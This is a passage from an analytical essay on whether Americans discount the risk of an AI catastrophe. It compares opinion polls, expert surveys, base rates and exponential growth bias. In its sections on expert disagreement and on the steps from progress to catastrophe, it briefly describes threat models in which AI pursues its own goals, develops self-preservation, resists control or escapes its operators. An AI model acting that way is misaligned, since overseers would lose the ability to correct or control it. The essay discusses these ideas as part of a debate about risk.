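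Two-thirds of the respondents in August 2026 still left AI off their lists. Some of them may consider it a serious danger but have thought of three worse ones, as Ruth did. On the other hand, the question doesn't mention AI, but it does tell people to think about human extinction, which they may rarely do otherwise. A question about the biggest problems facing the world would probably produce fewer mentions of AI as a threat to human survival.

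In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven, or write in another.

| Cause | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| An extreme volcano or tsunami | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |

YouGov's 16% is well below the 24% that the Observatory got from its open question four months later, although one would expect more people to choose AI from a list than to think of it alone. Prolific's users may think about AI more. The Observatory also asked for three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents could stop after one, and those who chose anything picked 2.3 causes on average. AI is often a second or third choice, so people are more likely to name it when they have to give three answers.

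AI was close to volcanoes and far behind nuclear war. It had also been fifth in 2023, when YouGov asked about concern instead, so Americans seem to have placed it in the middle of the list for some time. The Observatory's later figures suggest it has since moved up, but the closed list from 2025 is too old to confirm that.

### AI among other political issues

The Argument's poll asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. Of all voters, 27% called extinction likely, but 25% did so without putting AI among their top two issues, so only about 2% did both. That is barely more than the 1.6% one would expect if the two answers were unrelated (27% of the 6% who put AI in their top two).

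About 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be larger or zero. The poll suggests that believing extinction is likely hardly makes voters more inclined to prioritize AI.

About two-thirds of the 6% of voters who prioritised AI did not call extinction likely, so most had other reasons for prioritising it. These may have included jobs, children or the electricity used by data centres, and some voters may have wanted the government to help the industry grow. A rise in the share of voters who name AI as a top issue would therefore be poor evidence that more of them fear a catastrophe.

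The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. The poll allowed only two issues, so some of them may have put AI third. It also took place before a summer of heavily reported incidents with AI agents, so AI may rank higher now. Even so, most of the 25% chose two other issues over something they expected to end the human race. Some probably hadn't thought through what they had just agreed was likely, and others may have thought politicians could do nothing about it.

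### Party, age and country

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, the rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national figure.

Other polls from September 2026 show a similar divide, though its size depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll of 18 to 21 September. The Politico poll found a smaller gap on whether AI might destroy humanity. At least a moderate risk was seen by 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's, even though Trump has played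 down such fears. The parties may differ more about AI's ordinary harms than about extinction, or the stronger phrase "very serious" may have brought out the difference.

YouGov's list of extinction causes from August 2025 appears to show the reverse, with Republicans (18%) more likely than Democrats (12%) to choose robots or AI. But respondents could choose at most three causes, and Democrats had less room for AI because they were more likely to choose climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans) and a pandemic. A group that worries more about AI can therefore still choose it less often if it also worries more about other causes. Chance may also explain some of the 6-point difference.

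Young people are more worried than old people. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more concerned about several other possible causes of extinction, including asteroids and alien invasion, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. Part of the difference therefore reflects a broader fear of extinction among the young.

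Experience with AI doesn't seem to remove the fear. In the same poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Age probably explains some of this. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they understood very well what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Comparing users and non-users of the same age would be more informative. On the milder question of whether AI worried people at all, Rutgers found by August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried, about the same as the public as a whole.

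All of these figures are American. The 2024 Swedish survey offers a rough comparison on likelihood. About a third of respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control at some point, but fewer than one in ten expected them within ten years. Losing control of a machine doesn't have to end in extinction, so the Swedish figure isn't equivalent to The Argument's 27%. Still, it suggests that Americans aren't alone in taking the possibility seriously while placing it some way off. The survey didn't cover political priorities, so it can't show whether Swedes are as unlikely as Americans to make AI one of theirs.

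### What survives of the claim that the public discounts the risk

The table sets the main American results side by side.

| Measure | Poll | Sample | Outcome in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults, by telephone | AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
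| Perceived likelihood | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Perceived likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% call it likely |
| Unprompted mention | Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026 | About 300 adults on Prolific | Any three causes of extinction within 100 years | 34% mention AI |
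| Choice from a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Up to three likely causes of extinction | 16% choose robots or AI |
| Salience | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Top two political issues | 6% name AI |

It is no longer accurate to call Americans unconcerned about an AI catastrophe. That description was more accurate at the end of 2024, when just over a third told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. It still partly holds for the most extreme outcome, about which only 18% were very concerned in spring 2026.

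The evidence on likelihood is more mixed. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk, and far fewer call extinction likely, but people who reject "likely" may still find the probability alarming. When YouGov asked the same people about likelihood and concern in 2023, the shares answering "likely" and "concerned" were almost equal. The apparent gap between these measures in 2026 comes from different polls, so some of it may be due to differences in wording.

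Surveys that ask the same people about both capability and danger give firmer evidence of discounting. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, while 45% were concerned about it ending the human race. So at least 9% of adults thought AI had surpassed people or was likely to, but weren't concerned about it ending the human race. If only those who were very concerned count as concerned, the minimum rises to 36%. The true shares are probably higher, since some people who don't expect AI to surpass humans are still worried about extinction.

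Many of those people may have sound reasons for thinking that a more intelligent machine would not kill everyone. But a quarter of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. Their choice needs a different explanation, because they accept the danger but give it little weight when setting their priorities.

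## Do people have good reasons to doubt the warnings?

People have good reasons to doubt any particular estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but much weaker reasons to treat the chance as zero. Experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Many of the best-known warnings also come from people who sell AI. Someone who knows only this can reasonably decline to call extinction likely, as most American voters did when The Argument polled them in 2026.

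### How far experts disagree

The most familiar expert estimate comes from the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked different groups of researchers three versions of the extinction question. The 5% that made headlines was the median answer to the question about "future AI advances" in general, and adding "within the next 100 years" didn't change it. When the question was about humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. It should have been no higher than 5%, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. YouGov's respondents were similarly inconsistent about nuclear weapons in 2023.

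The estimates also varied widely around the medians. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, which raised the means to between 14% and 19%. Yet 68% thought AI that outperforms humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so a researcher who welcomes advanced AI may also consider it quite dangerous.

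Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. That assumption seems to have made little difference. The median answer was 5% for extremely bad outcomes on the question that included it, and 5% or 10% on the extinction questions, which didn't state it. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. This objection is harder to answer, because the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers.

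Other critics object to who ran the survey and who answered it. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but leaves plenty of room for self-selection. People who worry about extinction may have been more likely to answer, but so may people who find the subject silly.

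A University College London survey gives a very different impression. It asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%), the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%). Answers about controlling AI, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment add at most another 7%.

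Karanam's conclusion that extinction is not what worries AI researchers is fair if it means what worries them *most*. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation, which is already doing harm. "Malicious use" could cover anything from a fraudulent email to an engineered virus, and few respondents said which they meant. When Grace and colleagues asked about such dangers one at a time, 73% of researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey is therefore good evidence about researchers' priorities, but not about the probabilities they would give.

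In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of machine learning and found two clusters of belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe.) People in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge by themselves. The groups disagree mainly about what sort of thing AI will be, which nobody can yet settle by observation.

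Field suggests that some of the doubt comes from not knowing the arguments. In his survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship. Their answers would account for some of that correlation, since their work requires knowing these ideas and most of them are worried. People who find the danger far-fetched also have little reason to study it.

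Field gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, and their opinions barely changed. An excerpt by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who warns about loss of control, had much the same effect as a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reading the arguments would change doubters' minds.

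People can also doubt the size of the risk and still take it seriously. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The disagreement is just as wide among people who have thought about the subject at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who held opposing views. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, while all the concerned participants were specialists in the field.

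Higher numbers sometimes reflect a broader definition of catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers along the way. On average, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if nobody took new precautions. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts may put the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 below the 85% that 18 independent 10% risks would imply. The survey counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean the end of humanity will badly misread the result.

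### Failed prophecies and missing base rates

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not happened. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return in 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines that decade killed a small fraction of that number. People who have ignored several such warnings and lost nothing have some reason to ignore the next one.

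Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, can be used to estimate how much a record of false prophecies should count against the next one. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 false prophecies, the next would have about a 1% chance of being true. A long record of failure therefore justifies a low estimate, but not zero, and 1% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, as the arithmetic below shows.

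The rule also assumes that the predictions are alike. Miller based his on the Book of Daniel, so his mistake is not evidence about computers. Ehrlich's mistake is more relevant, because he extended a real trend and underestimated how people would adapt to it. Nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of extinction, so any generation that looks back will find only failed ones, however dangerous the past was. This problem doesn't apply to predictions of smaller disasters, such as Ehrlich's.

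A base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, would be better evidence than a list of past predictions of doom. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and Laplace's rule turns that record into an extinction risk of about 0.03% per century. This is a sensible starting estimate for volcanoes and asteroids, which have been a threat throughout that time. Capable AI has existed for only a few of those years, so the record is almost no evidence about its risk. Anyone who wants a base rate for AI first has to decide whether it resembles earlier machines or the arrival of a more intelligent species, which is most of what the experts disagree about.

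Forecasting tournaments partly test habitual scepticism. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about several threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. AI was an exception. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

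The assumption that nothing dramatic will happen is useful elsewhere, but it misled forecasters about AI's capability. That doesn't mean it will also mislead them about catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they saw. A layperson therefore can't yet settle the matter by trusting whichever camp has the better record.

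### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason to doubt the warnings without doubting AI progress. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being independent beings with plans of their own. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists.

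Their case relies on the theory of how inventions spread. In slides for a talk on the argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build with it, people's early use of those products, and the slower adaptation that follows. A model may do very well in tests long before anyone turns it into a useful product. If each stage takes time, AI can improve very fast in the laboratory while the world changes slowly, and people get a chance to notice and correct problems. The public could then reasonably accept the capability trends and still discount catastrophic risk, since rapid progress in capability would not imply rapid loss of control.

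Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis that AI is a normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A reader may accept the description and doubt the prediction. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also gives little protection against dangers that don't depend on adoption, such as a single group using one model to try to make a pathogen, or a system escaping its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could reply that making a pathogen also takes equipment and practical skill, so even misuse faces real-world obstacles. But a technology can be normal in this sense and still do harm, as burning coal did by changing the climate.

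*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. They may want that, but it doesn't make the essay wrong.

Experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how far AI progresses. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years of its start. The median estimate was 2% if AI became no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

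Many people who doubt that a catastrophe is likely may do so because they doubt that AI will reach that second level soon, which is a coherent position. Ruth's estimate of 2% is also within the range of expert opinion, though she was thinking of extinction, a much worse outcome than the one in the survey. But even experts who were told to imagine slow progress put the risk above zero.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

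The leaders of AI companies are unreliable sources about AI because they gain or lose money depending on what people believe about it. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot. Anthropic (2026) found in its late-2025 survey that 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is an AI company, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust.

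Neither question asked whether people believe what companies say about danger. Someone might refuse to let a tobacco company write health rules but still believe its admission that smoking kills. But critics have read the AI warnings as advertising. When prominent researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that they were essentially saying "hold me back!", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Fear could also encourage regulations that established companies can afford but small rivals can't.

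Direct evidence that ordinary people hear the warnings this way is hard to find. Landymore took Politico's September 2026 poll as a sign of the opposite, that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings. The poll shows that many people see a risk, but they may have learned of it from films, scientists or the news instead. A better test would be a survey experiment that gave everyone the same warning and varied only whether a chief executive or an independent scientist had signed it.

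Distrust of the companies does not simply keep people from worrying. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have both had that concern and distrusted the companies' leaders. Many of them may worry partly because they distrust the people in charge, since a careless or dishonest developer is one possible cause of losing control of AI.

If a company with something to sell would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, its warning gives us no reason to believe in the danger more or less than we did before. A company can profit from a true statement, so the sales motive doesn't prove that the danger is invented, as some people assume. Not all the warnings come from companies. Field cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio as arguing that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

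Independent experts would be more persuasive messengers if they agreed. Their disagreement makes AI an awkward subject for consensus messaging, which tells people what share of experts accept a claim. It is also not obvious which experts are independent. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Experts in the private sector may have seen good practice that academics miss, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

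### What a small chance of losing everyone is worth

Disagreement among experts is not evidence of safety. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge say it will stand and the other half say it has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, a driver who can't tell who is right shouldn't conclude that it is safe. Averaging the two estimates gives about a one-in-twenty chance of collapse. To dismiss the danger, the driver would need a reason to think the worried engineers are wrong.

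A small chance can also matter if the loss is large enough. The usual way to compare such risks is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next century. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, or an average of 800,000 a year. If the chance is 0.01%, the average is 8,000 a year. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization.

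| Chance that AI kills everyone within a century | Average deaths a year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000,000 | More than three times as many |
| 1.5% | 1,200,000 | The same |
| 1% | 800,000 | Two-thirds as many |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | Less than 1% as many |

The conclusion depends on the probability, which nobody can measure. By this reckoning, AI should be regarded as a bigger killer than traffic if the probability is above 1.5%, but can be left well down the list if it is 0.01%. Reasonable people hold both views. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration would be even further apart. If their estimates were chances of everyone dying within a century, one side's would imply an average of 16 million deaths a year and the other's 96,000.

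Even similar people can give very different estimates of the risk. American graduates gave a median of 5% when answering in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when answering in odds. Multiplied by 8 billion people, the first estimate implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. This calculation makes a guess look like a statistic, but doesn't make it more reliable.

A more general objection is that expected loss gives too much power to anyone who can describe a large enough disaster. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives in return. If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is 1,000 lives, so the method seems to imply that you should hand it over. Almost everyone thinks you should keep your wallet. If the method fails here,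 it may also fail for AI, especially when people count the trillions who might live in future centuries as well as the 8 billion alive now.

The comparison with the mugger is limited because nobody has a serious argument that the stranger can save a trillion lives, while the median estimate among thousands of AI researchers has been a 5% or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment. Engineers and insurers deal with smaller risks every day. The objection is stronger against people who concede that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion but still want that risk to dominate policy.

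The probabilities of AI's benefits are also unmeasured. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone but, by helping scientists develop vaccines, lowers the chance of extinction by a pandemic from 2% to 1%. The two effects cancel out, so stopping AI would not reduce the overall risk of extinction. These figures are invented, and most others in this debate are not based on measurement either. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of researchers gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so a calculation that includes only the bad ones omits benefits that these researchers also consider possible.

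Avoiding numbers altogether doesn't help. A government that spends nothing on the danger is acting as if the chance were very small or nothing could be done about it, without having measured either. What can be done about a risk also matters more for spending than its size. Seat belts are known to save lives at a modest price, but it is much less clear what a given sum spent on AI safety would prevent.

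The same arithmetic looks less alarming to an individual. A 1% chance over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, a little lower than the average person's chance of dying on the road, which is roughly 1 in 6,700. Most people accept that risk and don't choose their member of Congress based on road safety. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and treats AI the same way is at least consistent. The main reason to treat AI differently is that extinction would kill everyone else too, so anyone who cares about children, future generations or humanity's survival has more to lose than her own life. The argument also doesn't apply to voters who think extinction *likely*, since they believe they face a much greater risk than any driver does.

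### When the public is more pessimistic than the experts

Pew found in 2024 that AI experts were far more optimistic about AI than the American public. This is nearly the reverse of the worried experts and complacent public that talk of the public discounting AI risk tends to suggest. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August and 1,013 experts between August and October, drawing the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences.

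| View of AI | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

Some of the gap between experts and the public probably reflects who the experts are. They chose to work on AI, and many earn a good living from it. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a field with more women might be closer to the public's view, though still more optimistic.

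These answers are about AI's overall effect, so they don't show who thinks extinction is more likely. But other evidence doesn't suggest that the public's estimates are especially low. In 2023, Rethink Priorities got a median estimate of about 15% from Americans, three times the figure AI Impacts got from researchers that year, though the questions were worded differently. Anyone who claims that lay people underrate the danger therefore needs to specify whose estimates they are comparing them with.

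For a less extreme disaster, the order is reversed. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public put the chance at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The specialists most often had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, which people outside the field may rarely think about. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public were much less accurate than experts and superforecasters on short-run questions, so the higher figures deserve more weight. Americans may therefore be underestimating the risk of a serious accident, even though they may also be too pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives.

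## Why does belief in rapid progress not lead to belief in catastrophe?

Someone can accept that AI is progressing fast and doubt that a catastrophe is likely without making a mistake in reasoning, because a likely catastrophe also depends on several other claims that they may doubt. Psychologists and campaigners have also suggested that mistakes might keep people from expecting a catastrophe, such as misjudging exponential growth or failing to imagine an event that has never happened. Experiments have demonstrated exponential growth bias for savings and epidemics, but there is much less evidence that any of these mistakes explains doubt about an AI catastrophe.

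### The beliefs between progress and catastrophe

A person who expects humanity to lose control of AI and die out must believe that AI will keep improving until it can outdo people at skills such as planning, persuasion and hacking. She must also believe that such systems would act on goals of their own, that attempts to control them would fail, and that nobody would stop them in time. Polls about the speed of AI progress don't measure these last three beliefs.

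Suppose someone puts the chance that AI advances enough to make catastrophe possible at 80%. Given that progress, she sees a 50% chance that the systems have dangerous goals, then a 30% chance that control fails, and then a 50% chance that nobody stops them in time. Multiplying the four gives 6%. She finds none of these steps far-fetched, but her estimate is close to the AI researchers' median of 5%, and she would tell a pollster that extinction was unlikely. If she were certain of the progress, her estimate would rise only to 7.5%.

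That last figure holds only if faster progress leaves the other chances unchanged, which is doubtful. More capable systems may be harder to control, and rapid progress leaves less time to build safeguards. If certainty about progress also doubled her estimate of the chance that control would fail, the total would be 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to reason like this, since their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was five times higher if AI matched the best humans by 2030 than if it remained a capable assistant. Much of the disagreement about what capability trends imply therefore concerns how closely the four beliefs are connected.

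Splitting a danger into steps can also make it look too small. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined probability of about 11% when multiplied, but people may forget that once several steps have happened, the next becomes more likely. The calculation also leaves out misuse, in which someone wants to cause mass death and safeguards and practical obstacles fail to prevent it. This can happen even if the AI has no goals of its own.

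Field's survey suggests that people with experience of machine learning disagree mainly over whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent with goals. The public may doubt a later step in the argument, since YouGov found more worry about weakening human oversight than about extinction. None of the polls described so far measured all four beliefs in the same people, which would be the obvious way to find out which step people doubt.

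Even the claim that progress will continue can be disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. An exponential curve fitted METR's original data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's conclusion that the growth is exponential. A curve that later flattens can look exponential for years, so a good fit doesn't rule out a slowdown, though AI could become dangerous before one happens.

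### Adding when one should multiply

People who accept that AI is improving exponentially may still underestimate where this leads. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant proportion. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe it with a single number, α, which stands for how accurately a person perceives compounding. If something starts at 1 and grows by a proportion *i* in each of *n* periods, the person expects it to reach:

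(1 + α*i*)ⁿ + (1 − α)*i* × *n*

When α is 1, the second part disappears and the person gets the right answer. When α is 0, the first part stays at 1 and the person adds the same gain every time, as if a bank paid interest only on the original deposit. A person with α between 0 and 1 compounds some of the growth and adds the rest.

A quantity that doubles every six months is 64 times larger after three years. Someone who assumes that it grows by the same amount every six months as it did in the first six expects it to be 7 times larger.

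| Time | Correct multiple (α = 1) | Partly biased (α = 0.6) | Fully biased (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 18 months | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 30 months | 32 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 3 years | 64 | 19.2 | 7 |

The error is small at first, so someone who checks their forecast after a year may see little wrong with their method. METR's measure has grown at a similar pace. Over three years, it would grow about 48-fold if it doubled every 196 days, and about 330-fold if it doubled every 131 days.

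The middle column describes a typical American. Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample ten questions about investments, paid people for accurate answers and let them use calculators or ask friends. The median α was 0.6, about a third of people had an α of 0, and 96% underestimated compound growth to some degree. Showing them a graph made no difference. The bias was also unrelated to education or age, so it is a poor explanation for why young Americans were twice as likely as old ones to tell YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending humanity.

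People can know about exponential growth bias and still show it. In an experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than four-fifths of participants thought other people would underestimate the number of future cases, but participants still showed the bias themselves. Describing growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage helped. Levy and Tasoff's formula suggests this is because dividing the same time into fewer, longer periods gives people fewer chances to forget compounding. For example, doubling every six months is the same as quadrupling every year, but a fully biased person expects a sevenfold increase over three years from the first description and a tenfold increase from the second.

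### What happened when researchers corrected the error for Covid-19

The bias could matter politically if people oppose action because they underestimate growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested this in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, with Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020, when known US cases were doubling about every three days.

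Participants first guessed the total number of virus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 46%. They misjudged the shape of the curve rather than simply playing down the virus, since their early guesses were too high. Conservatives misjudged it more than liberals did.

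Next, Lammers and colleagues gave a random half of a new group a three-sentence warning that cases kept doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume steady growth. Those who read it guessed closer to the true curve, though still too low, and were more supportive of social distancing.

In a third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Half of them first wrote down an estimate for every third day along the way. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who went straight to the answer, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. In a statistical analysis, the higher estimates appeared to account for the extra support. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, also found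 that a short lesson reduced the bias and raised approval of restrictions.

None of the three American experiments measured whether anyone stayed at home. It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the corrections worked, where earlier attempts had failed, because people were following the epidemic closely and had personal reasons to understand it. Few Americans follow AI benchmarks that closely.

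The epidemic was also much simpler than AI. Thirty-two times as many infections meant roughly 32 times as many people at risk of dying, and everyone could see how staying apart would slow the spread. An AI system that can complete tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as likely to kill everyone. Perfectly correcting how people judge growth would change what they expect AI to be able to do, but they would still need to be persuaded that it would have dangerous goals and escape control.

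### Does the bias affect judgements of AI?

Writers on AI often assume that belief in rapid progress does lead to belief in catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to predict AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, and suggests that humanity may once again be failing to understand exponential growth. It also concedes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A reader who finds "5,000 times more capable" hard to believe may simply not know what it would mean. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues say that difficulty understanding exponential growth makes scenarios of runaway AI feel unrealistic, but they tested which messages appeal to people and did not test this explanation.

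The most detailed attempt to test the idea is a doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which asked Americans in September 2017 when computers would be able to do twelve tasks, four of which computers had already done. For those four, the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people, depending on the task, said "never". People had clearly underestimated AI, but that may be only because they hadn't heard about recent results, such as a program beating professional poker players, and not because they misjudged exponential growth.

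Meikle predicted that the public would forecast later dates than AI experts, which would have been better evidence of the bias, but he found the opposite. His participants gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040, while AI experts had said 2045 in an earlier survey. For passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered at least four years before the public.

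He did find a very large bias when he asked about bank deposits. 98% of participants underestimated how much a deposit growing 50% a year would be worth after 20 years. They had to guess without a calculator, and the question was not about AI.

Only one of Meikle's six studies randomly assigned people different growth rates for AI. Participants read that machines would take over, or help with, 50,000 American jobs by 2018, and that the number would then rise by 50,000 a year, by 10% a year or by 50% a year. They then rated their agreement that machines would do, or help with, essentially all jobs by a given year. Agreement averaged 3.99 out of 7 in the 50,000-a-year group, where the given year was 4516, and 3.63 in the 50% group, where it was 2055.

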